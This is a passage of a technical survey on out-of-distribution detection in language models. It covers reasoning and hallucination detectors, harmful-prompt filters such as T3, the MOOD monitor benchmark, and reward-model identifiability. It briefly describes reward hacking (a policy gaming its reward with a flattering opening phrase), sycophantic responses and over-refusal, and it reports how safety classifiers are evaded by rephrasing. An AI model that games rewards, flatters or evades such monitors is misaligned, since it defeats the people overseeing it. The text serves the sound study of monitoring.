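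All the OOD texts in the summarisation tests came from different sources than the reference texts, so a detector could succeed by recognising features specific to a publisher or website. For example, when Ren and colleagues removed the sentences of a Newsroom article one at a time and compared the scores, they found that embedded tweets with emojis made the article look OOD, while the main text looked in-distribution. Flagging stray tweets may be useful, but it isn't evidence that the detector would flag an unfamiliar subject.

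Neither paper includes a fairer test, such as fine-tuning a summariser on BBC articles without sports coverage and then giving it BBC sports reports. The nearest evidence is the experiment with news categories, where pretrained features that had separated whole datasets perfectly reached only 0.55. Fine-tuning changes a summariser's features, so they may do better, but summarisation has no class labels to make them separate the subjects.

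Detection is also harder when the reference is broad. Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model, using its varied pretraining corpus as the reference. The average AUROC over five kinds of text was 0.87 for AP-OOD, 0.78 for perplexity and 0.68 for the Mahalanobis distance. On posts from the forum 4chan, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.35, meaning it tended to rate them as more typical than the model's own training data. Hofmann and colleagues add that larger models are trained in several stages on different data, which makes it unclear which distribution should serve as the reference.

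## Detectors on reasoning, hallucination and harmful prompts

A general-purpose language model has no equivalent of the BBC corpus, a single set of texts that defines what is normal for it. Researchers who apply OOD detectors to such models therefore choose a smaller reference set or do without one, and the meaning of a high score depends on that choice. Work on mathematical reasoning has used 360 arithmetic problems as the reference, and work on harmful prompts has used about 40,000 harmless prompts. A recent detector of false answers uses no reference texts.

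### Different problems with the same answer

The average feature vector of the output worked well for out-of-distribution detection in summarisation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that it worked poorly for mathematics, because very different problems can lead to nearly the same output. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Different answers also share most of their tokens, since a tokeniser builds numbers from ten digits and a few symbols. The answers to one set of easy arithmetic problems contained 16,136 tokens but only 14 distinct ones, whereas a 10,000-token sample of translations contained 2,980 distinct ones. Averages over so few distinct tokens lie close together, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues call pattern collapse.

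The questions are hard to separate too. An embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector, placed 2+3+4 closer to x^2\*y^3\*x^4 (cosine similarity 0.83) than to 8-0+9 (0.65), although 8-0+9 is the same kind of problem as 2+3+4. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used one branch of MATH, a collection of competition problems, as the reference and another as OOD. The AUROC of the question's Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.38 to 0.89, depending on the pair of branches. When the outputs were full worked solutions instead of bare answers, the range was similar, from 0.40 to 0.92.

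Their alternative tracks how the model's features change from layer to layer. A language model computes a feature vector for every token at each layer. Averaging over the output tokens gives one vector yₗ per layer, and the sequence y₀, y₁, …, y_L is a path that can differ between two problems even if it ends in the same place. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith dataset and measured how far the vector moved from each layer to the next. Up to about the 20th layer, MultiArith problems and unfamiliar ones looked alike. After that, the movement soon became small for MultiArith problems but stayed relatively large for the others. They interpret this as a sign that the model has largely solved a familiar problem by then and needs only small adjustments. This is plausible, but we can't tell what the model is computing from the size of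 the movement.

To turn this into a detector, they fitted a Gaussian to the reference vectors at every layer. If f(yₗ) is the Mahalanobis distance at layer l, the trajectory volatility score is

S = (1/L) Σₗ |f(yₗ) − f(yₗ₋₁)|

Suppose one problem has distances of 4, 5, 5 and 4 at four successive layers, and another has 4, 9, 2 and 4. A detector that uses only the last layer gives both problems the same score. Their volatility scores are (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.7 and (5 + 7 + 2)/3 ≈ 4.7.

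The paper also offers a theorem that paths are more likely to differ when their endpoints coincide. The theorem assumes the vectors at different layers are independent draws from a uniform distribution over an unbounded space. No such distribution exists, so only the experiments support the method.

### What a volatile path indicates

The reference was MultiArith, with 360 problems for fine-tuning and 240 for testing. The far-OOD problems came from five branches of MATH, and the near-OOD problems from five other sets of word problems. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with OOD as the positive class:

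| Detector | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.787 | 81% | 0.601 | 89% |
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 53% | 0.594 | 86% |
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 0.759 | 68% | 0.603 | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance, output | 0.749 | 75% | 0.445 | 86% |
| Trajectory volatility | 0.988 | 5% | 0.926 | 28% |

The gain was smaller on GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Volatility reached an AUROC of 0.935 on far-OOD problems and 0.949 on near-OOD problems, against 0.863 and 0.832 for the input distance. The method also beat the older detectors on multiple-choice questions, where every output is one of four letters. A smoothed version was less dependable, raising the far-OOD AUROC on GPT2-XL to 0.965 but cutting the near-OOD AUROC on Llama 2 from 0.926 to 0.570.

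All these figures measure departure from MultiArith, one small, easy dataset on which the researchers had just fine-tuned the model. They confirmed that the other datasets were OOD by showing that the problems exceeded the base model's abilities. The labels therefore rest partly on the performance definition, while the score measures distance from MultiArith.

A volatile path is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. On Llama 2, Kendall's τ between the volatility score and correctness was 0.16 for both kinds of OOD problem, while the older detectors reached at most 0.08. Each figure pools MultiArith with the OOD problems, so even the 0.16 may partly reflect the model's better results on MultiArith. The test of correctness was also crude, because an answer counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the output.

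### Tokens as classes

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, try to detect wrong answers directly. They treat every token in the vocabulary as a class. The last layer computes a logit fⱼ for each token j by multiplying the feature vector h by a weight vector wⱼ and adding a bias if there is one.

They adapted two detectors from image classification. Let a be the token with the highest logit and μ the mean of the training features. NCI measures how closely the feature vector points towards the winning token's weights:

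NCI = wₐᵀ(h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖

The other detector, fDBD, measures how far the feature vector would have to move before a different token had the highest logit. For another token j, that distance is at least (fₐ − fⱼ)/‖wₐ − wⱼ‖. If the two logits are 20 and 18 and the weight vectors are 4 apart, a shift of 0.5 is enough to make the logits equal. The detector divides each distance by ‖h − μ‖ and averages over the other tokens. For both detectors, a low value suggests a wrong answer.

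Liu, Pourreza and colleagues made three changes to adapt the score to language models. Computing μ over an entire pretraining corpus is impractical, so they replace it with the point at which the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible. Distances to thousands of irrelevant tokens add noise, so they average only over the k competing tokens with the highest logits. Since an answer has many tokens, they also average the score over all generation steps.

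The first change removes the reference data by setting μ to a feature vector at which all logits are equal. For Llama 3.2 3B, the main test model, this is the origin, because the model has no bias terms. NCI is then fₐ/‖h‖, the highest logit divided by the length of the feature vector, and involves no comparison with known texts. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, NCI had a higher AUROC with the origin (0.661) than with a mean computed from CSQA's training questions (0.628).

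### Results on wrong answers

The models reasoned step by step before answering. Any incorrect final answer counted as a "hallucination", including one caused by a slip in arithmetic. AUROC here is the chance that a detector rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen 2.5 7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
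|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

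SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy generate several answers (three in these tests) and check whether they agree. This works better for short factual questions than for reasoning, where two correct solutions can look different. NCI and fDBD need only one answer and add less than a millisecond to the 32 milliseconds that Llama takes per token.

The advantage is consistent but often small, and at an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8, many wrong answers still score as safe. On the larger Qwen 3 32B, fDBD reached 0.806 on GSM8K, but NCI (0.758) did slightly worse than perplexity (0.769). The advantage can also shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

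The comparison also included Chain-of-Embedding, a method from the same group as trajectory volatility. It also follows the features through the layers but uses no reference set. On GSM8K, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.61 with Llama, and 0.75 and 0.76 with Qwen. So a signal from the layers can be useful in one model and nearly useless in another.

### Is a false answer out-of-distribution?

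A wrong answer is out-of-distribution (OOD) under the performance definition, but only because that definition counts anything the model handles badly as OOD. Under the other definitions, a wrong answer is not necessarily OOD. The right and wrong answers in these tests came from the same model, answering questions from the same datasets. If a model often makes a particular mistake, text containing that mistake is typical of its output.

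TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. A false answer probably repeats something that many people have written, so it is likely to be well inside the pretraining distribution. NCI still reached an AUROC of 0.682 on this benchmark, against 0.638 for perplexity. It must be detecting something other than unfamiliar text, most likely the model's uncertainty about which token to choose.

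The analogy with image classifiers is also loose. An animal classifier has no correct class for a photograph of a car, whereas a language model that answers wrongly almost always has the tokens for the correct answer in its vocabulary and fails to choose them. This failure is closer to misclassification, which Hendrycks and Gimpel treated as a separate problem from OOD detection. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues argue that both problems amount to measuring uncertainty. Their experiments support using uncertainty to find wrong answers but don't show that the questions were unusual, and a detector based on uncertainty would still miss wrong answers that the model gives confidently.

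### A model of harmless prompts

Most safety filters are classifiers trained on examples of harmful text, and they can miss kinds of harm missing from those examples. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) model only harmless prompts and flag whatever departs from them. Their detector, T3, takes its name and motivation from the typical set. Its reference set was about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. The main text lists Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and an appendix adds HH-RLHF.

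Three embedding models each turn a prompt into a vector. T3 then computes four measures per embedding model. Each depends on neighbourhoods, where a prompt's neighbourhood is the ball around it that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour within its own set:

| Measure | What T3 computes for a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether it lies in the neighbourhood of any reference prompt |
| Density | How many reference neighbourhoods contain it |
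| Recall | What share of the reference prompts lie in its own neighbourhood |
| Coverage | Whether its own neighbourhood contains any reference prompt |

This gives twelve numbers per prompt. One version of T3 fits a mixture of Gaussians to the numbers for harmless prompts, and the other fits a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around those numbers. Both versions treat a prompt as OOD if its numbers are unusual.

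Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the test. A prompt tested among near-duplicates has a tiny neighbourhood that probably contains no reference prompt, but its neighbourhood would be larger among unrelated prompts. Across four sets of harmful text, adding recall and coverage to precision and density reduced FPR95 from between 21% and 35% to at most 1.6%. An operator who checks prompts one at a time would need a stored set of other prompts to compute recall and coverage, and the results would depend on that set.

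Ganguly and colleagues also compared two simple distances on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the safe texts had an AUROC of 0.944, and the Euclidean distance had 0.733. The difference shows that it helps to account for how much safe texts vary in each direction. But a plain Mahalanobis distance did worse in their larger comparison, with an AUROC of 0.726 on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, and 0.272 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The AdvBench score means that it usually ranked a harmful request as more normal than a harmless one.

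### The 2.0% on OffensEval

T3 did far better on OffensEval, with an AUROC of 0.994 and an FPR95 of 2.0%. The paper compares this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a safety classifier it describes as the best baseline. But three other baselines had a lower FPR95 than DuoGuard on the same data, though still much higher than T3's: Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, at 51.7%; the classifier PolyGuard at 53.2%; and a version of Llama Guard, another safety classifier, at 70.0%.

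The reported FPR95 figures, including the 2.0%, seem to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when 95% of safe prompts pass. If so, T3 missed 2.0% of the offensive posts and raised false alarms on about 5% of safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues instead define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but two of their results don't fit that definition. A test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts gave 4.35%, which is two of the 46 harmful prompts, whereas ten false alarms among the safe prompts would be 4.0% and eleven would be 4.4%. Another test, with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, gave 22.17%, which matches 133 of the toxic prompts but no whole number of safe ones.

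### Harmful and harmless texts from different places

The OffensEval result has a larger problem because the harmful texts were social media posts and the safe texts were mostly instructions to a chatbot. A harmless post about football would also differ from the reference. T3's AUROC of 0.995 or more on violations of policies about computer code has the same problem. The safe half of that test came from the general collection of prompts rather than from ordinary programming requests, so a detector could do well by recognising code.

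Studies of supervised classifiers show how strong such cues can be. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple classifiers on language models' features to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using several of the datasets that appear in the T3 tests. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A method that only counted words and short word sequences usually exceeded 95%. The classifiers performed much worse on new datasets. One built on Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 15% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

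GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. The classifiers accepted only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. After GPT-4o had also changed the phrasing, they accepted 83% to 100% of the rewrites tested. They had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. Alarming words also misled the classifiers, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that used them, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

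*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested malicious-prompt detection on 18 datasets, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The AUROC for detecting malicious prompts was 0.996 when training included every dataset and 0.912 when it excluded the dataset being tested.

T3 never trains on harmful prompts, so it cannot learn the style of a harmful dataset in this way. Its tests can still overstate its ability, because any difference between the sources of the safe and harmful texts can raise its score.

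### Stricter tests of T3

OR-Bench reduces the difference in source between harmless prompts, which it selects because language models often refuse them, and toxic ones. The better version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.934, practically the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. Llama Guard had a lower FPR95 (15%) than either version of T3 (22% and 25%). Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. The result therefore shows that T3 can learn to recognize borderline harmless prompts from thousands of examples, but not how many it would flag if fitted to ordinary prompts, which is what over-refusal would mean for most users.

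WildGuardMix contains both harmful and harmless prompts, but the T3 test took its safe prompts from the usual collections, so the safe and harmful prompts still came from different sources. The test also counted any prompt that WildGuardMix marked as adversarial as harmful, even if the request itself was harmless. This label mixes unusual form with harmful content, which should favour a detector of unusual form. Even so, the AUROC on the human-labelled part was 0.888, well below the 0.994 on OffensEval, although PolyGuard reached only 0.784.

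T3 also did poorly on plainly worded harmful requests. On XSTest, a set of short questions, T3's two versions had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard. On BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts, they had 0.61 and 0.73, compared with 0.85 for DuoGuard. Harmful requests in ordinary language are close to the reference, so a classifier that has learned about harm has an advantage in detecting them.

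The hardest test used HH-RLHF, in which people compared two responses to the same prompt. The preferred responses served as the reference and the rejected ones as OOD. Every method scored about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the reference, because many preferred responses contain profanity and the two responses in a pair are often nearly identical. They conclude that T3 needs a carefully chosen set of safe examples. A rejected response may also just be less helpful than the preferred one, without being unusual or harmful.

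### A benchmark with a stated reference

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, designed a benchmark, MOOD, that avoids part of this problem. They trained their own safety classifiers on about 85,000 labelled conversations that leave out certain kinds of failure, then tested for those kinds. The failures are OOD with respect to this training set, though not necessarily the pretraining data. In three of the seven test sets, including one of extreme flattery, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and only the response is of a new kind, so a detector can't succeed by recognising an unfamiliar style of prompt.

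With the threshold set for few false alarms on familiar safe conversations, the classifier alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45%, a larger gain than Feng and colleagues got from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters.

MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to test whether detectors raise false alarms on text that is merely unusual. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless but unusual conversations like these to the training data, so that they are no longer OOD.

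## What "in-distribution" means for a preference score

A training example for a reward model has more parts than a text or a photograph. Someone chooses a prompt x, one or more language models write two responses to it, and a judge a picks the better one. The probability of a labelled comparison is therefore a product of several terms:

p(x) × p(y₁, y₂ | x) × p(a) × p(choice | x, y₁, y₂, a)

The prompts, the responses to each prompt, the way responses are paired and the people who judge them can all change separately. Suppose the developer of the BBC summariser trains a reward model on summaries of BBC articles. Professional editors judge the summaries, and each pair contains either two short summaries or two long ones. New comparisons can then be in-distribution (ID) in some respects and out-of-distribution (OOD) in others:

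| New comparison | Prompt | Responses | Pair | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short summaries of a CNN article, judged by editors | OOD | ID | ID | ID |
| A short summary of a BBC article and a copyright notice, judged by editors | ID | OOD | OOD | ID |
| A short and a long summary of a BBC article, judged by editors | ID | ID | OOD | ID |
| Two short summaries of a BBC article, judged by schoolchildren | ID | ID | ID | OOD |

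In the third row, both summaries are of a familiar kind, but no training pair compares a short summary with a long one. Adding 5 to the reward of every long summary would therefore not change the reward difference within any training pair, or the loss, so the data don't determine whether a long summary should score higher than a short one. In the last row, the text is the same whoever judges it, so a detector given only the prompt and responses can't detect a change of judge.

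Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with the rewards implied by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested two of these shifts separately. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same labellers judging both. For the response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses for GPT-4 to judge. The implied rewards were less accurate under both shifts. In a larger test that mixed the shifts, ordinary reward models beat the implied rewards in 52% of comparisons on ID data and over 90% on OOD data, so most of the difference did not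 show up in ID accuracy.

The choice of pairs also affects what a reward model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach format or refusal but not subtle truthfulness. The choice of pairs affects test results too. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models on the response pairs that two of them disagreed about most, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Agreement with the judge ranged from 25% to 92%. The average was about 50%, as expected when two models choose opposite responses and only one can be right. The ranking differed substantially from that of RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark.

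### The data do not fix the level of a reward

Let r be a reward model and c any function of the prompt, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

So r and r′ have the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and the same training loss, and further comparisons of this kind could never distinguish them. The data determine the differences between the rewards for responses to one prompt, but not the level of those rewards.

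Suppose two responses to prompt A have rewards of 2 and 1, and two responses to prompt B have rewards of 6 and 5. A detector that flags rewards above 4 flags both responses to B. Adding c(A) = 5 and c(B) = −3 changes the rewards to 7 and 6 for A, and 3 and 2 for B, so the detector flags both responses to A instead. Both versions fit the training comparisons equally well, so an unusually high or low reward is not in itself evidence of an unusual input. *Poolwise* (2026) also points out that the choice of c can make the between-prompt share of reward variance any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

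Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a general way to decide when such ambiguity matters. A source of data determines a reward function only up to a certain set of changes. The ambiguity is harmless for an application if none of those changes affects its result. The offset c(x) is harmless for best-of-N, which compares responses to a single prompt. It is also harmless for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, where the ideal policy is

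π(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x)

Here κ is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/κ), so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same. But the offset affects a detector that applies one threshold to the reward or the energy score across all prompts. A reward model can therefore be good for its main purpose even if the level of its rewards carries no reliable information.

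Other kinds of data would fix the level more firmly. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between sequences of actions, including sequences with different starting points, leave only one constant undetermined, shared by all starting points. By analogy, comparing responses across prompts would leave one overall constant instead of a separate offset for each prompt. Ratings of individual responses also constrain the level, because a regression on ratings penalises any shift away from them.

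### Reward models that agree on the training distribution

The offset causes trouble when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum or median of several rewards is meaningless if each model has its own offset. If one model gives two responses 12 and 11 and another gives them 1 and 3, the minimum always comes from the second model, merely because its level is lower. They therefore add a small penalty to the loss:

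η × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

The pairwise loss does not change with c(x), so even a tiny penalty weight η determines the level of the rewards. For a given prompt, the penalty is smallest when the rewards of the compared responses average zero. A reward of 3 then means that a response scores 3 above that average, which reflects its estimated quality rather than how familiar it is.

Luo and colleagues divide each model's rewards by their range over the whole dataset to adjust for differences in scale. The offset can still affect the result because it can widen that range, even though it cancels in the difference between two responses. A model whose offset varies a lot between prompts therefore ends up with smaller normalised differences.

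Even reward differences between responses to the same prompt can be poorly determined away from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. At the largest of three sizes, with 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the highest reward to different ones more than half the time. The offset can't explain this, because it doesn't affect which summary ranks highest. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of new responses diverged further, especially when the penalty for drifting was weak.

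### Four reference sets

An OOD detector for a reward model compares new responses with a reference set, and the obvious choice is the preference data the reward model learned from. Half of the responses in those pairs are the rejected ones, so a bad response can be entirely typical of the reference set.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured how far a reward model's features for new responses were from the average for a sample of UltraFeedback training examples. The responses came from language models trained by DPO with penalties of different strengths. As the penalty increased, the responses were closer to the average (rank correlation −1 between penalty and distance), but the scores from an ensemble of reward models differed more (rank correlation +1). A response near the average of the preference data can therefore still have an uncertain reward. The paper suggests this happened because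 the responses had become less varied and fell in a region where the ensemble's scores differed. Distance to a single average is also a crude measure, because a response can be close to the average without resembling any training example.

A second option is to use responses from the SFT model, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF (2025)* does. These are examples of what the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, but the reward model didn't necessarily learn from them. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the responses compared in preference data generally do not come from the SFT model. In their dialogue experiments, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote those responses, while the SFT model was a version of PaLM 2. So a response can be typical of the SFT model but new to the reward model. For the same reason, a penalty for drifting from the SFT model doesn't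 necessarily keep responses where the rewards are reliable.

A third option is to use samples from the policy, the language model being trained with reinforcement learning. This reference changes during training. If reward hacking makes the policy open every answer with the same flattering phrase, that phrase soon becomes typical of the reference. A detector using this reference could catch a sudden change between two stages of training, but not a gradual drift away from the preference data.

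The fourth option returns to the preference data but checks a response one token at a time.

### Which tokens does the preference data support?

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats writing a response as a series of actions. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action a is the next token. The behaviour policy β(a | s) is the distribution of the next token in the reward model's training data. A token is supported if β(a | s) > 0, and a response is supported if all of its tokens are.

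To estimate β, they keep the part of the language model that predicts the next token, which developers normally remove when turning the model into a reward model. The same network then produces both a reward and next-token probabilities, and its training loss combines the pairwise loss with an ordinary next-token loss.

Reinforcement learning uses a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward after choosing token a. The method changes how training updates this value:

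Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)] if β(a | s) > 0, and Q_min otherwise

Here s′ is the text with the new token added, a′ is the token after that, γ discounts later rewards, and Q_min is the lowest possible value. The rule therefore rates an unsupported token as the worst possible choice, however high a reward the finished response would get. Unlike a general penalty for drifting, the rule lets the policy change a lot as long as it uses only supported tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, training converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

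Taken literally, the condition β(a | s) > 0 would make every response supported, because a softmax never outputs zero. If support were based on token counts in the data instead, hardly anything except the training responses would be supported, because most sequences occur only once after the first few words. Dai and colleagues therefore require β(a | s) > 0.0001. Thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked well, but learning was slower at 0.001 and 0.0000001. They suggest that too high a threshold rejects some familiar tokens and too low a threshold accepts some unfamiliar ones.

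"Supported" here means "not too improbable", so the definition shares some of likelihood's problems. If a vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and all are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.00003 and none is supported, even though the low probabilities only reflect the number of plausible options. Longer responses are also more likely to contain an unsupported token. If one token in a thousand falls below the threshold by chance, about 5% of 50-token responses contain at least one, compared with 39% of 500-token responses. A repetitive response may contain no unsupported tokens.

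The rule was still informative in their experiments. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. Dai and colleagues collected responses during reinforcement learning and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. They then checked how often the smaller model and the gold model preferred the same response:

| Training run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
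|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so they may also differ from supported responses in other ways, such as how strongly the policy had exploited the reward model. The table shows that rewards are less accurate for unsupported responses, but not that the unsupported tokens cause the errors.

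When the rule was used in training, the gold reward kept rising along with the smaller model's reward, whereas with most other methods the gold reward eventually fell as the smaller model's reward rose. In a separate test judged by GPT-4o, the final policy beat the starting model in 61.5% of comparisons, compared with 46.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 51.8% for a method that used the lowest reward from an ensemble. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an OOD prompt may have no ID response, in which case restricting the response cannot make its reward reliable.

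### New preferences: a distribution shift or a different target?

A user may want something that the original judges didn't. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,097 cases to test whether reward models adapt to different preferences. For each case, language models wrote four responses to the same request, differing in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each response, designed to make that response the best of the four. In one case about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers.

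Each response is therefore the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to the other three. A reward model that ignored the stated preference and always ranked the four responses in the same order would choose the best one 25% of the time and get 50% of pairwise comparisons right. These are some of the results for the 24 reward models tested:

| Reward model | Best of four | Pairwise accuracy | Same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt |
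|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank the responses | 49.27% | 69.77% | 16.34% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which outputs one number | 49.16% | 69.97% | 57.95% |

The best models clearly respond to stated preferences, but they choose the wrong response about half the time. Qwen's rankings usually changed when the same preference was worded differently. The Skywork model had the highest pairwise accuracy here but came seventh of ten on Luo and colleagues' disputed pairs, so a good result on one set of comparisons may not carry over to another.

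In this benchmark, a new preference is best understood as a possible prompt shift. The task is still to find the response that best fits the request, and the prompt contains the information needed to do so, so a single function r(x, y) could in principle rank all the responses correctly. Whether the prompts are OOD depends on each reward model's training data, and low accuracy alone doesn't show that they are. The prompts and responses are synthetic, and Zhou and Li leave open whether human-written ones would change the rankings.

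However, the prompt may not state the preference. Suppose editors prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability 0.9, and schoolchildren prefer it with probability 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is +2.2 for the editors and −2.2 for the schoolchildren. A model trained on equal numbers of judgments from both learns a difference of 0, which matches the pooled data but neither group. A model trained only on the editors' judgments is confidently wrong for the schoolchildren, even though its training data included exactly this kind of prompt, response and pair. This change of target can be detected only by knowing whose preferences the reward should represent. Luo and colleagues note that the human judgments in existing benchmarks often come from particular demographic groups.

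## The energy score on a reward model

The comparisons that train a reward model do not fix the level of its rewards, but LeVine and colleagues built an OOD detector that depends on that level. They treat the two responses to a prompt as two classes and put their rewards, r₀ and r₁, into the energy formula:

S = −log(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

An input with a high energy score counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). The paper uses this score because it needs only the model's outputs. A feature distance needs the internal activations and a set of reference examples, and developers may release neither.

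The justification for the energy score comes from classifiers, where training raises the logit of the right class. But training a reward model raises its logit for the responses that judges preferred and lowers it for the ones they rejected, even though both are training examples.

### Translated summaries and random words

The experiments used one reward model, which the OpenAssistant project built on the pretrained language model DeBERTa. The test data were human comparisons of English summaries, with the text to be summarised as the prompt. To create OOD cases, LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The model's download page, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), lists three other training datasets, so the summaries used as the reference are only part of what the model learned from.

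The results, averaged over the three languages, were:

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Energy AUROC | Energy FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.631 | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.728 | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.771 | 60.2% |

The energy score ranks translated pairs above English ones more often than chance, but it is too weak to use as an alarm. LeVine and colleagues don't state which class is positive for FPR95, but an error rate of 60% to 72% is poor under either convention. (The results for single languages give an FPR95 of 60.88% for French prompts. This is probably a misprint for 68.88%, which fits the reported mean and standard deviation.)

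Translating the responses reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts reduced it by 2.0 points. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found a similar pattern with a different shift. They trained reward models on responses from 17 language models, using another reward model's judgments as the "gold" standard. On new prompts, one reward model's rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.705 with the gold rankings when the same 17 models wrote the responses, and 0.587 when four other models wrote them.

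To control the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. At a rate of 25%, one sentence included the phrase "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". The AUROC of the energy score rose with the share of altered words, and damage to responses was again easier to detect than damage to prompts. The translations behaved like English text with about 15% of its words altered. LeVine and colleagues suggest that the translations were fairly familiar to the model because it had been pretrained on several languages. They don't claim that random words resemble any shift that occurs in practice.

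Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than expected. The model therefore seems to score a summary largely without using the text it summarises. This also limits the detector, because a score computed from the rewards can't reveal a change that hardly affects them.

### Poor calibration near the reference, good calibration far from it

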